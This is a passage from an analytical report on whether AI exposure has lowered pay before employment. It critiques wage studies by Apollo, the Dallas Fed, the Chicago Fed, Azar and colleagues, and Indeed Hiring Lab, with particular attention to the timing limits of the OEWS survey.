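|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | 1990 to 2007, by region | Yes, as regional averages |
| Dauth and colleagues | 1994 to 2014, by county and by worker | Yes |
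| Bessen and colleagues | Five years after a firm's burst of spending | Yes |
| Kogan and colleagues | Five or ten years after a patent | No, for individual workers |

Short leads would be hard to see even in yearly figures. The German county data record the job each person held on June 30. If a plant freezes pay in August and starts cutting jobs the following February, both changes first appear in that June's figures, so the six-month lead disappears. If the plant freezes pay in May and starts cutting jobs in November, the same lead looks like a full year. When the pay freeze starts on a random date, a six-month lead has a 50% chance of disappearing and a three-month lead has a 75% chance.

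Annual earnings make it even harder to tell whether wages or work fell first, because they combine pay rates with time worked. A worker who takes a 4% pay cut in January and one who loses two weeks of work both end the year with about 4% less. Annual earnings also understate pay cuts made late in the year. An 8% cut on October 1 lowers that year's earnings by only 2%.

The date of a technology is often uncertain too. Kogan and colleagues date a technology by the year the patent office grants the patent, typically about three years after the application. Firms may start using it before the patent or long after. Kogan and colleagues also checked whether workers' earnings growth predicted which occupations would face new technology two to five years later, and found essentially no relationship. Pay therefore did not predict labor-saving technology several years ahead, but this does not rule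 out a fall in pay between a technology's arrival and the first job losses.

The Dutch study comes closest to showing whether pay or employment changes first, because it dates automation purchases and measures days worked and wage rates separately. But Bessen and colleagues found so little change in wage rates that its timing could hardly be determined. Detecting a lead of a few months would require monthly pay and employment records for the same people, and the month in which their employer began to automate.

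## Occupational wage statistics since ChatGPT

The most quoted evidence on AI and pay comes from much coarser data than monthly records of individual workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes average pay and job counts for about 830 occupations each year, using an employer survey called Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS). Researchers have compared these averages, or similar ones by industry, before and after ChatGPT, and they disagree about whether pay has fallen in work exposed to AI. The best-known estimate of a pay loss is probably too large, and the survey is poorly suited to showing whether pay or employment fell first.

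### The Apollo study

Edlich and Slok, economists at the asset manager Apollo, were able to match OEWS figures for 2015–2025 to Anthropic's scores of observed AI use for 321 occupations. They call an occupation highly exposed if it scores at least 0.5, and only eleven do. About 5.8 million people, or 3.7% of the US labor force, work in those eleven occupations.

Edlich and Slok report that real pay growth in these occupations fell 6.7% behind after 2023. The gap was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and not significant in the highest-paid quarter. They also found no significant effect on employment. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 per exposed worker, and suggest that firms are profiting from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

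Slok maintained this view in Apollo's *AI is retraining workers not replacing them* (September 2026), citing a New York Fed survey in which 34% of service firms that use AI were retraining staff and only 4% reported layoffs. The layoff figure does not include firms that simply stopped hiring.

Between 2022 and 2024 the eleven occupations changed as follows:

| Occupation | Exposure score | Employment | Real pay |
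|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.75 | −17.2% | −6.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.70 | −5.3% | +2.6% |
| Data entry keyers | 0.67 | −14.0% | +3.2% |
| Medical records specialists | 0.67 | +0.1% | +2.1% |
| Market research analysts | 0.65 | +7.8% | +2.1% |
| Medical transcriptionists | 0.64 | −11.5% | −1.5% |
| Sales representatives (wholesale, non-technical) | 0.63 | −0.5% | −1.3% |
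| Database architects | 0.58 | +3.7% | −2.7% |
| Financial analysts | 0.57 | +16.9% | −0.2% |
| Software testers | 0.52 | +1.7% | −2.9% |
| Statistical assistants | 0.51 | −12.1% | −5.4% |

Jobs and pay have moved in every combination of directions since ChatGPT's release. Programmers lost jobs and pay, data entry keyers lost jobs but their pay rose, market research analysts gained jobs and pay, and financial analysts gained jobs but their pay fell slightly. This fits David Autor's warning that exposure to AI alone cannot predict either outcome.

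Edlich and Slok's wage regression weights all occupations equally, regardless of size. Customer service representatives make up nearly half of the 5.8 million workers in the eleven occupations, and their average pay rose faster than prices. Weighted by number of workers, real pay in the group rose about 0.8% over these two years.

### What the 6.7% measures

Edlich and Slok describe the 6.7% figure as a decline in wage growth in their summary but as a gap in percentage points in their results. Axios and 凤凰网 also give it in percentage points, while The Next Web wrote that pay grew 6.7% more slowly. If pay elsewhere grows 3% a year, growth that is 6.7% slower means pay rises 2.8%, while growth that is 6.7 percentage points lower means pay falls 3.7%.

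The equation instead measures the loss in the level of real pay by comparing the 2023–2025 average with the 2015–2022 average.

Even this is hard to reconcile with the rest of their results. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay fell by an average of 0.9% in the eleven occupations and rose by 0.4% in the other 310, so the gap widened by only 1.3 points. If there was no gap in 2022, it would have had to jump to about 18% in 2025 to average 6.7% over the three years. Otherwise, most of the gap must have opened before ChatGPT existed.

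Edlich and Slok also tried other cut-offs. The estimate is 1.9% for occupations with a score of at least 0.4. For those with a score of at least 0.6, it is 1.7% and not statistically significant. They describe the 6.7% as lying between these two, but it is higher than both. Seven of the eleven occupations score above 0.6. If those seven were 1.7% behind and all eleven were 6.7% behind, the remaining four would be about 15% behind. Real pay in those four fell by between 0.2% and 5.4% from 2022 to 2024.

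The most likely explanation is that 6.7% is the predicted gap between an occupation with an exposure score of 0 and a hypothetical one with a score of 1. Edlich and Slok report an estimate for blue-collar occupations, but none of the eleven is blue-collar. A regression cannot estimate the effect of a yes-or-no variable that is "no" for every occupation in the group, so that estimate must use the exposure score itself. If the headline estimate does too, the predicted gap between the eleven, which average 0.63, and the others, which average 0.15, is 0.47 × 6.7%, or about 3%. On either reading of the cut-offs and the scores, a loss of 2% to 3% fits the published numbers much better than 6.7%.

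The breakdowns by type of worker need the same caution. The largest gap is 24.3%, for service workers, but Edlich and Slok advise care because the sample is small. Medical transcriptionists are the only service occupation among the eleven, and their real pay fell by 1.5%. The claim that the best-paid workers escaped is also uncertain. The estimate for the top quarter is a 2.8% loss with a wide margin of error, and the difference between the top and bottom quarters falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

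### Did jobs really hold steady?

Edlich and Slok estimate that employment fell by 6.4%, almost the same as pay. The fall in employment is not statistically significant because job counts vary much more than average pay, which makes the 95% range wide, from a loss of about 21% to a gain of about 11%. Their case that AI lowers pay without reducing employment rests on that lack of significance.

Apollo's method produces too wide a range to detect an effect of the size that other counts suggest. The Next Web cites US government statisticians who found that jobs in 18 exposed occupations fell by 0.2% while total payrolls grew by 0.8%, a difference of one percentage point.

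Some of Edlich and Slok's breakdowns show significant job losses. Among occupations in the second-lowest quarter by pay, a 0.1 higher score was associated with about 5% fewer jobs, if those estimates use the score. Employment also fell significantly among service workers, though again only one of their occupations is highly exposed. In both groups, employment fell by more than pay.

Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute thinks AI may well be reducing demand for some jobs and pushing down their pay, but finds Apollo's sample too small to be convincing, according to 凤凰网. The spread of pay changes supports his objection. Over two years, real pay changes across the 321 occupations had a standard deviation of 6 points. The average change for eleven occupations picked at random would typically differ from the overall average by nearly 2 points, which is more than the 1.3-point gap between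 2022 and 2024. 凤凰网 also points to earlier overhiring by technology firms. Demand for programmers cooled markedly after the pandemic, which could have held back both their jobs and their pay.

Daron Acemoglu objects that large effects on pay would be surprising this early, because many occupations do not yet use specialized AI tools widely. Edlich and Slok can answer that they measure actual use, unlike most earlier studies. But they use scores that Anthropic published in March 2026 and apply them from 2023, so an occupation that took up Claude in 2025 counts as exposed two years too soon.

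The cut-off also leaves out occupations that seem to have been hurt by AI. Writers and authors score only 0.25, yet between 2022 and 2024 their employment fell by 11.5% and their real pay by 12.7%. Pay can also fall steeply in occupations where people hardly use AI. It fell by 29.5% for broadcast technicians, who score 0.02, and by 17.8% for music directors and composers, who score 0.04. Treating every large fall in an occupation's pay as a sign of AI would therefore raise many false alarms.

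### Pay where experience counts

The Dallas Fed's analysis of February 2026 asks why exposed industries could lose workers without paying the remaining ones less. Scott Davis, in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, starts with industries. (Scott Davis is not the Davis who surveyed laid-off workers in Illinois.)

| Change since fall 2022 | Employment | Average weekly pay, not adjusted for inflation |
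|---|---|---|
| All US industries | +2.5% | +7.5% |
| The tenth of industries most exposed to AI | −1% | +8.5% |
| Computer systems design | −5% | +16.7% |

Pay growth in computer systems design stands out, but the most exposed industries as a group are only one percentage point ahead. Part of the lead in computer systems design may come from a change in who works there, since Davis notes that employment has fallen mainly among people under 25. If 15 of every 100 workers there were juniors, experienced workers earned twice as much, and the industry lost 5 juniors and nobody else, average pay would rise by about 2.4% without anyone getting a raise. That is roughly a quarter of the lead, so the change in workforce probably doesn't explain all of it.

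Davis then compared AI exposure with pay growth since 2022 in 205 occupations and found no relationship. He suspected that two opposite effects were canceling out. Experienced workers know things that aren't in textbooks, while new graduates mostly have textbook knowledge, which AI can also supply. As in Autor and Thompson's account of the two kinds of clerks, AI would then take over the expert part of a beginner's job and the routine part of an experienced worker's job.

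To test this, he used BLS estimates of what entry-level and experienced workers earn in each occupation. The percentage difference between them is the experience premium. It is under 10% for fast-food cooks and dry cleaners, 40% for the median occupation, and over 100% for lawyers and credit analysts. He let the effect of exposure on pay growth vary with this premium. His published estimates fit approximately

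change in pay growth = −0.28 + 0.0058 × experience premium in percent

where the change is in percentage points, for each standard deviation of extra exposure. Where experience earns nothing extra, exposure lowers pay growth by 0.28 points. At the median premium the effect is −0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. It turns positive at a premium of about 49% and reaches +0.2 points for occupations in the 90th percentile.

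The pattern agrees with Apollo's finding that the lowest-paid exposed occupations do worst, insofar as experience earns little extra in low-paid work. But the effects are small. If the 0.28-point effect recurs every year, it adds up to less than 1% over three years, while pay growth in these occupations has averaged 2.2 points above its pre-pandemic trend.

For a forecaster, the difference in wage trends between occupations with high and low experience premiums matters more than the average. Employment in the exposed industries fell while pay held up, so a forecaster watching average wages would have had no warning. Davis's results suggest that if wages weaken first anywhere, it will be in exposed occupations where long experience adds little to pay. He did not estimate employment effects by experience premium, so his results cannot show whether employment in those occupations fell later.

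### Studies that find no penalty

*Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Chicago Fed working paper by Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), compares occupations using scores that Microsoft researchers derived from 200,000 Copilot conversations. From 2019 to 2024, average pay rose by about 22% in the 38 highest-scoring occupations that could be matched and 25% in the 35 lowest-scoring ones, before adjusting for inflation. Employment rose by 4% in the high-scoring group and fell by 1% in the low-scoring group. Broady and colleagues read this as a sign that AI has so far mostly helped workers instead of replacing them.

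Their yearly figures look less reassuring if the period is split at 2022, the last survey before ChatGPT:

| | Highest AI scores | Lowest AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay, 2019–2022 | +13% | +4% |
| Average pay, 2022–2024 | +7% | +21% |
| Employment, 2019–2022 | +2% | −7% |
| Employment, 2022–2024 | +2% | +6% |

After 2022, both pay and employment grew more slowly in the high-scoring group. This would support Apollo's argument about pay, but the numbers are too unusual to rely on. Most of the difference in pay growth comes from a 13% rise in a single year for the low-scoring group. That group has only 35 occupations, including dishwashers, roofers' helpers and oral surgeons, so a few large raises can move its average. Oral surgeons' pay, for example, rose by 52% over the five years. Employment in the low-scoring group was also recovering from the pandemic, when it fell by almost a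 tenth.

Average pay rose in some occupations that lost about half their jobs, so it would not have revealed the losses. The number of telemarketers fell by 51% between 2019 and 2024, while their pay rose by 22%, the same as in the high-scoring group as a whole. Switchboard operators lost 47% of their jobs while their pay rose by 28%. The remaining workers may have been more experienced, and raises in low-paid work were unusually large in these years.

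Other comparisons add to the disagreement. Axios' *AI is creating more work, countering the doomers for now* (2025) reports that the fund manager Vanguard found faster growth in both pay and jobs in the most exposed occupations, the opposite of Apollo's result on pay. Tech.co's *AI Boom Hasn’t Altered Labor Force or Wages* reports that a European Central Bank study found no significant effect on wages, although US jobs at high risk of substitution had declined by more than 4% since 2019 while low-risk jobs grew by 13%. Industry data in InvestMacro (2026) are consistent with Apollo's findings. Where AI could do tasks more or less on its own, pay grew more slowly and employment did not change significantly. Where AI mainly assisted people, employment rose by 3.6% for each standard deviation of exposure.

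Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, a working paper from Equitable Growth, found that exposure is a significant but minor positive predictor of pay. They estimate that people in well-paid jobs that require a lot of education are more exposed. This link predates ChatGPT, since office work has long paid more than manual work. Exposed jobs can pay more than other jobs even if their wages are growing more slowly.

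### Why the survey blurs the timing

Apollo and the Chicago Fed both compare OEWS figures across years, as do Azar and colleagues for part of their study. The Bureau of Labor Statistics advises against using the survey this way in its *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions*. The survey is designed to give a detailed picture of one point in time, and it gets that detail by pooling three years of responses.

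Each year's estimate combines six rounds of the survey, called panels, taken every May and November. The May 2023 estimate, for example, uses panels from November 2020 through May 2023. Each year, two new panels replace the two oldest. Together, the six panels cover 1.1 million workplaces and about 57% of US employment.

The agency raises wages collected in 2020 to 2023 levels by assuming that pay in each detailed occupation has changed at the same rate as pay in a broader group of occupations. If bookkeepers' pay has fallen behind that of other office workers since 2020, the adjusted older panels will not show it.

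Suppose an occupation's pay fell by 6% relative to its broader group in December 2022 and stayed there. If the six panels count equally, OEWS would show this:

| Estimate for | Panels taken after the fall | Fall in the estimate | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1 of 6 | 1% | Spring 2024 |
| May 2024 | 3 of 6 | 3% | Spring 2025 |
| May 2025 | 5 of 6 | 5% | Spring 2026 |
| May 2026 | 6 of 6 | 6% | Spring 2027 |

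In these statistics, a sudden 6% pay cut would look like a decline lasting more than three years, and the average fall over 2023–2025 would be 3%. Apollo's method would therefore understate an early effect of AI. This delay also makes the 6.7% gap harder to believe, because an average gap of that size in these years would require pay to have dropped by about 13% almost as soon as ChatGPT came out.

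The pandemic was a much larger shock than AI has been so far, yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics warned that its May 2020 estimates did not fully reflect it, because most of the survey responses were collected before it began.

The agency handles employment differently from pay when it pools the panels, which makes it harder to tell which moved first. It adjusts the number of jobs in each industry to recent payroll counts, but it takes the mix of occupations within the industry from all six panels. If call centers close, the loss of customer service jobs appears quickly. If they stay open and replace half their agents with software, the loss appears over three years, as a pay cut would. So when a whole industry shrinks, jobs can seem to fall before pay even if both fell in the same month.

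The agency also changed its methods shortly before ChatGPT's release. In May 2021 it began using a model to fill in data for workplaces that were not sampled or did not respond. In May 2022 it began using the exact wages that private and local-government employers reported, instead of sorting wages into 12 ranges. If these changes shifted an occupation's average wage, its wage trend would seem to change just before the release. Apollo's regression removes a shift that is the same for every occupation, but not one that affects programmers more than cooks.

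Occupations also change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics takes three years to move the survey to a new list of occupations, and it finished the latest move in May 2021. Data scientists, one of Apollo's 321 occupations, have no figures before then.

### What yearly averages can support

OEWS is better suited to comparisons between years that share no panels, such as May 2022 and May 2025, whose estimates both came after the changes in method. Apollo's published changes for each occupation should understate any actual change because they compare the 2022 and 2024 estimates, which share a third of their panels. The May 2026 estimates will be the first based only on responses collected after ChatGPT's release.

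Such a comparison could reliably show a large, lasting loss across many occupations, but not a loss of 2% or 3% in a group of eleven, because occupations' pay varies too much for other reasons. Including more occupations or following the same ones for longer would reduce the noise. The survey is more useful for Davis's approach than as a source of one overall number, because Davis splits 205 occupations by experience premium and tests a specific theory.

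The averages do not distinguish pay cuts from changes in who holds the jobs, because OEWS does not record workers' age, experience or education. The survey also leaves out the self-employed and most bonuses, so its figures would not show whether AI is lowering freelancers' rates or shrinking year-end bonuses.

Studies that use official averages have so far variously found that pay fell without a clear fall in jobs, that jobs fell without a fall in pay, and that neither fell. None of them dates a change in pay precisely enough to show whether it came before or after a change in employment. Because the official figures are pooled and published nearly a year late, the 6% pay cut of December 2022 would have reached half its true size in them only in the spring of 2025, about 28 months later.

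## Pay offered for new work: job advertisements, starting pay and freelance rates

Official wage averages are also slow to change because they include people who agreed their pay in earlier years. Advertised pay, starting salaries and freelance rates are set for new work, so they should react to AI sooner.

If one worker in five starts a new job each year at 10% less than before, and everyone else's pay keeps up with the market, the occupation's average pay takes about three years to fall by 5%, while starting pay falls by the full 10% at once. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, also treats advertised pay as an early signal of what employers will pay new hires and, later, existing staff.

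Studies still disagree about the direction in which pay for new work is moving in occupations exposed to AI. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín find that it has fallen well behind, while Indeed's data show advertised pay rising fastest in these occupations.

### Comparing occupations inside one firm

Azar and colleagues study six service sectors that depend on office work: information, finance, real estate, professional services, company management and administrative services. They measure the pay of all workers using OEWS median hourly pay for 431 occupations in 37 industries from 2018 to 2025. For new positions, they use records through June 2026 that Revelio builds from online resumes and professional profiles. Revelio's raw US files cover 148 million workers.

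They follow about 1.7 million cells in the Revelio data, each covering one occupation at one firm in one metropolitan area. Each cell gets an exposure score from 0 to 1, based on the Eloundou ratings. Many official occupations contain several more detailed ones with different ratings, so two firms' accountants can score differently if their specialties differ. The score is fixed based on the people in the cell on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a firm's later hiring can't affect it.

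The regression for starting pay is

log(starting pay in a cell in year *t*) = cell's usual level + firm's effect in year *t* + metropolitan area's effect in year *t* + β*ₜ* × exposure + θ*ₜ* × remote-work share + error

The most important control is the firm's yearly effect, which removes pay changes common to all of a firm's jobs in a given year. If a software company lowers all its starting salaries by 5% in 2023, β does not change. It changes only if starting pay for the company's programmers falls relative to that of, say, its building managers. This answers much of the objection that technology firms had hired too many people, since a general squeeze on pay at those firms does not affect β. The remote-work share, the proportion of an occupation's advertisements that offered remote work before ChatGPT, allows for a separate shift in pay among jobs that people can do from home.

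Azar and colleagues express their results as the difference between an occupation at the 10th percentile of exposure and one at the 90th. They report a loss of 10.8% in starting pay and 8.7% in posted pay by 2026, and of 4.9% in OEWS median pay in 2025. The other yearly figures in this table follow from their published coefficients:

| Year | Starting pay | Median pay of all workers (OEWS) | Direct moves to another employer, per 100 workers |
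|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −3.9% | −2.2% (not significant) | −1.9 |
| 2024 | −4.1% | −6.7% | −2.7 |
| 2025 | −7.7% | −4.9% | −2.9 |
| 2026, to June | −10.8% | no data | −3.1 |

In the four years before 2022, starting pay in exposed and less exposed cells moved together to within about 0.6%, which is unusually good support for the parallel-trends assumption.

The pay columns are not quite comparable because the exposure gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles is wider in OEWS (about 0.61) than in Revelio (0.43). Over an equal gap, starting pay in 2025 had fallen more than twice as far behind as median pay, as one would expect if new positions react first. In 2024, though, median pay for all workers had fallen slightly further behind than starting pay, which is hard to explain if they do.

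### Did employment really hold up?

Azar and colleagues conclude that AI affected pay before it affected headcount. This is the most important claim for using pay as an early warning, and it rests on an estimate that showed no detectable change in employment.

Employment may have fallen substantially even though the change was not statistically detectable. Their average estimate for 2023–2025 is that employment in the more exposed occupations fell about 11% behind, more than twice the fall in pay from the same regression, but the true figure could plausibly be anything from a loss of more than a quarter to a gain of a tenth. The decline may also have begun before ChatGPT. Relative employment in exposed occupations dropped by about 13% between 2021 and 2022, although this drop is significant only by a loose standard. Edlich and Slok's case that pay fell while jobs held has the same weakness,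 and it uses the same official survey.

The Revelio data give better evidence that exposed workers are not being pushed out of work. Departures followed by more than 90 days without a new job did not rise, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about 3 workers per 1,000 a year. People who lose their jobs may be slow to update an online profile, which would hide some of any increase. This evidence covers only departures, and an occupation can shrink without a rise in departures if employers stop hiring.

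### Who lost pay

By 2026, starting pay had fallen 7.5% behind in junior positions, 3.2% in mid-level ones and 1.8% in senior ones, though the senior figure is not statistically significant. Rank mattered more than age, as juniors lost ground in every age group. The largest estimate is for juniors over 40, while at mid-level only people under 40 clearly lost ground. Older juniors may have lost more because they had fewer other job options, though Azar and colleagues can't identify the reason.

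Starting pay at each of the three ranks fell by much less than the overall estimate of 10.8%. Juniors fill 51% of new positions, mid-level workers 31% and senior workers 19%, and the average loss weighted by those shares is 5.1%. One possible explanation is that exposed occupations filled more of their new positions at lower ranks, which would reduce average starting pay even if pay at each rank did not fall. Azar and colleagues find that changes in new workers' gender, race, education and experience explain little of the loss, but they do not check changes in rank. The samples may also explain the gap, because each rank's estimate uses only cells that filled positions at that rank. For someone applying for a job at a given level, about 5% is the safer figure.

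The loss also varies by sector. Over the same exposure gap, it averaged about 8% in information, 5% in finance and 4% in professional services over 2023–2026. The other three sectors had no clear loss. One of them is administrative services, which under the official classification includes call centers, some of the most exposed work in the economy. Firms with more than 250 employees account for most of the effect. Their exposed occupations lost about 6%, compared with about 3% at smaller firms.

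### How far to trust the size

Revelio infers most starting wages, partly from job titles, so its figures can fall when a firm changes its titles but not its pay. Azar and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis with the pay that employers stated in their advertisements. The average effect over the whole period is then about three-quarters as large and still significant, so Revelio's modeling did not create the result.

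Pay disclosure laws can also distort data on advertised pay. Between November 2022 and January 2023, New York City, California and Washington State began requiring employers to publish pay ranges. This changed which advertisements mention pay at almost the same time that ChatGPT appeared. The regression removes any shift common to a whole city, but not one that affected office jobs more than others.

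Weighting matters too. If every cell counts equally, whatever the number of positions it usually fills, the average loss in starting pay drops from 5.8% to 2.5%. The OEWS estimate is even more sensitive. There Azar and colleagues multiply each occupation's employment by a statistical weight:

weight = (how common the occupation's exposure score is overall) / (how common that score is among similar occupations)

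An occupation that is much more exposed than others of its type gets a large weight. The weights are meant to remove the correlation between exposure and everything else that sets office work apart. Without them, the average loss in median pay over 2023–2025 shrinks from 4.6% to 1.3%. With another reasonable weighting method, it grows to 6.8% and is barely significant.

The smaller number fits the rest of the study better. If we again assume that one worker in five starts a new job each year and that nobody else's pay falls behind, the losses in starting pay would have lowered the average pay of all workers by about 2% by the end of 2024 and 4% by the end of 2025, over the OEWS exposure gap. The survey should show less than that, because it pools three years of responses. The weighted estimate for 2024 is 6.7%, which could be right only if employers held back the pay of existing staff about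 as much as that of newcomers, and faster than the survey could register.

Exposure scores also don't record AI use, and the 3.9% loss in 2023 came when few firms had yet built AI into their work. Azar and colleagues check this in two ways. When they replace the exposure ratings with Anthropic's scores of observed use, the effect is smaller but still negative. They also split cells by whether any worker lists generative AI skills on a profile. The loss in starting pay was about 7% in cells where someone did and under 3% in the others. The individuals who list such skills start on 8–9% more than comparable colleagues. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, but people may also add fashionable skills to their profiles because pay in their field is slipping.

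The strictest test compares cells in the same occupation and year but with different detailed specialties. This controls for any national slowdown in demand for an occupation such as programming, and the effect gets larger. The result is the study's best evidence against a post-pandemic explanation, though it relies on fine distinctions between specialties.

### The earlier version compared firms

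The first version of this research, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), instead sorted firms into fifths by how exposed their staff were to AI in October 2022 and compared the four more exposed fifths with the least exposed one. Relative to the least exposed fifth, starting pay fell 4.5% across the other four and 7.7% in the most exposed.

| Starting pay, average loss after ChatGPT | December 2025, between firms | August 2026, within firms |
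|---|---|---|
| Junior | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| Mid-level | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| Senior | stable or rising | 1.8%, not significant |

The 2025 version measured changes in starting pay for everyone at firms with many exposed jobs, including people whose own work AI barely affects. A slump in office-heavy businesses would therefore have looked like an effect of AI. The version also treated 2022 as the first year after the shock, although ChatGPT was available for only one month of that year. The August design fixes both problems, and the estimated mid-level loss shrinks by more than half.

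Both designs do show that juniors lost most. The earlier version also found that in 2024 the share of new positions going to juniors was about 4% smaller at exposed firms, and the mid-level share was correspondingly larger. These firms also hired people with less education at both levels. A shift toward mid-level hiring should raise average starting pay, so a change in composition is less likely to explain the 10.8%. It remains unclear why the overall loss exceeds the loss at every rank.

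### Fewer moves between employers

The effect on job moves was more uniform than the effect on pay. Before ChatGPT, about 97 of every 1,000 workers in these cells moved directly to another employer each year. Azar and colleagues estimate that going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure reduced that number by 28, or 28.8%. Moves fell for every combination of age and rank, including senior workers whose pay hardly changed.

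A firm's headcount changes by hires minus departures, so if departures fall by 30 per 1,000 workers and headcount stays level, hires must also have fallen by 30 per 1,000. Steady employment in exposed occupations therefore means that hiring fell sharply, not that jobs were unaffected. This partly reconciles the study with Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who find that the adjustment came through employment rather than pay.

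The yearly figures also suggest that direct job moves may have fallen sooner than starting pay. By 2024, direct moves had made 88% of the fall they would show by 2026, while starting pay had made only 37% of its fall. This order is consistent with fewer rival firms hiring, which should reduce job moves first and then weaken pay as workers lose their outside options. However, four yearly points, with half of 2026 missing, are weak evidence for a general rule. The strictest tests also cover only pay, so a cooling market for particular occupations could explain the early drop in moves.

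When fewer workers change jobs, the signal takes even longer to appear in average pay. About 16% of workers left their employer in a typical year before ChatGPT. At that rate, it takes about four years for half of an occupation's workers to be on new terms. At 13%, it takes about five.

### How responsive workers are to pay

The separation elasticity measures how strongly workers' departures respond to pay. Azar and colleagues estimate an average of −2.27, so a firm that pays 1% more can expect a departure rate about 2.3% lower, for instance 14.66% a year instead of 15%.

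A firm that expects people to leave may raise pay to keep them, so comparing pay directly with departures would give the wrong answer. To avoid this, the study splits occupations at random into two groups, estimates from one group how generous each firm is in general, and uses that estimate to predict pay in the other. A firm that pays its lawyers unusually well probably pays its analysts well too, for reasons unrelated to how likely the analysts are to leave.

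After ChatGPT, departures became less responsive to pay at every level of exposure, and the change was largest among the most exposed workers. To see what this could mean for pay, Azar and colleagues use a standard formula:

supply elasticity to the firm = 2 × separation elasticity (ignoring its sign)

markdown = 1 / supply elasticity

The formula gives the markdown as a share of pay. For the most exposed fifth, the separation elasticity fell from 5.16 to 2.95. The supply elasticity therefore fell from 10.3 to 5.9, and the markdown rose from 9.7% to 17.0%. A worker who adds $50 an hour would have earned about $45.60 (50 / 1.097) before ChatGPT and about $42.75 (50 / 1.170) afterwards, a 6.2% pay cut with no change in output.

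The paper presents this as the largest increase of all, because the markdown grew by 75% in the top fifth and by only 38% in the bottom one. Measured by its effect on pay, it is the smallest:

| Fifth of workers, with average exposure | Markdown before | Markdown after | Implied change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed, 0.39 | 26.7% | 36.9% | −7.4% |
| 0.50 | 25.0% | 37.9% | −9.4% |
| 0.57 | 21.9% | 34.8% | −9.6% |
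| 0.65 | 18.9% | 30.9% | −9.2% |
| Most exposed, 0.84 | 9.7% | 17.0% | −6.2% |

Taken literally, the growth in employers' power would have left the most exposed workers slightly better off relative to the least exposed, so it can't explain why exposed workers' pay fell behind everyone else's. Falling demand for their work would have to be the cause. Markdowns rose at every level of exposure, including the lowest, which looks more like the effect of the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom than of AI.

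Azar and colleagues rightly call the exercise an illustrative calibration. The 2 in the formula is based on the assumption that higher pay attracts recruits exactly as strongly as it keeps existing staff. The second line depends on firms setting pay at the level that maximizes profit, without bargaining, concern for fairness among colleagues or reluctance to cut wages. The $50 is also an assumption, because the study doesn't measure what workers add to revenue.

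### Advertised pay on Indeed

Indeed's data seem to contradict all this. In September 2026 Jack Kennedy of Indeed Hiring Lab sorted occupations by how much of their skill set generative AI could perform or reshape. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Is Cutting Jobs While AI-Exposed Pay Rises* (2026), advertised pay had risen since 2021 by 46% in the most exposed occupations (including software, data analysis, marketing and banking), 41% in moderately exposed ones and 25% in the least exposed (including nursing, food service and cleaning).

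Most of that gap reflects a change in which jobs employers advertise. *Is AI pushing pay down?* (2026), a summary by Four-Leaf, a company that sells interview practice, gives the entry-level share of postings with a salary in the most exposed occupations as 29% in 2021 and 10% in 2026. The senior share rose from 22% to 47%. If entry-level jobs paid $60,000, mid-level jobs $90,000 and senior jobs $140,000 in both years, this shift alone would raise the average from $92,300 to $110,500, or about 20%. Postings in the least exposed occupations also shifted toward senior jobs, by about a third as much.

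Kennedy's analysis includes three ways of adjusting for the mix. Each estimates how much faster advertised pay grew in exposed occupations after ChatGPT:

| Held constant | Extra growth in advertised pay |
|---|---|
| Mix of occupations | 5.7% |
| Job title | 4.7% |
| Share of postings at each level of seniority | 2.4%, not significant |

None of these shows a pay loss. Comparing advertised pay for the same job title over time can mislead, because the meaning of a title can change. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Modestino and Cheng, 2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for junior software developers fell 14–15% relative to those for senior ones, and that employers asked for more experience mainly within the same job titles. If "data engineer" used to require two years' experience and now requires five, advertised pay can rise 4.7% while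 a person with five years' experience is offered less than before. Holding seniority constant should help, but Kennedy cautions that it may remove part of AI's real effect if AI caused postings to become more senior.

Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) now classifies seniority by a job's responsibilities and training rather than its title or the years of experience requested. Across all US postings, 46% are entry-level and 14% are senior. The occupations most exposed to AI now have a very different mix.

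Indeed's findings conflict with those of Azar and colleagues partly because the two analyses make different comparisons. Indeed compares software jobs with nursing and cleaning jobs across all employers, while Azar and colleagues compare occupations within the same office-based firm. If software companies raised programmers' pay by 6% and other employees' pay by 10%, while cleaners elsewhere got less than 6%, Indeed's comparison would correctly show programmers' pay growing faster than cleaners' pay, and the within-firm comparison would correctly show it growing more slowly than their colleagues' pay.

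The difference in timing is harder to reconcile. Advertised pay for Indeed's two groups moved together for the first year after ChatGPT's release and diverged around 2024, whereas starting pay in the Revelio data was already falling behind in 2023. If AI was lowering pay for new work that early, the effect did not appear in the largest available set of job advertisements.

Indeed Hiring Lab reports that advertised pay across all jobs rose 2.4% in the year to June 2026 and has grown more slowly than prices since mid-2025, so its purchasing power has fallen.

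State data from a different source point in the same direction as Indeed's. InContext's *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?* finds that advertised pay in Indiana rose faster in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones, while postings fell more in the exposed occupations. The fall in postings seems to have begun before ChatGPT and may reflect the end of the post-pandemic hiring surge. A forecaster in Indiana who waited for advertised pay to weaken would have missed the decline in vacancies.

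### Freelance platforms

Freelance rates should give the earliest price signal, because freelancers have no fixed salary that clients would hesitate to cut. A copywriter who hears that AI can write product descriptions can lower the asking price the same day, and new competitors can join a platform just as quickly. Indeed's data on employees offer weak evidence of pressure on flexible work. Between early 2025 and early 2026, advertised pay grew 2.9% for salaried jobs but only 1.7% for hourly ones. Indeed Hiring Lab expects contractors and freelancers to be among the hardest hit.

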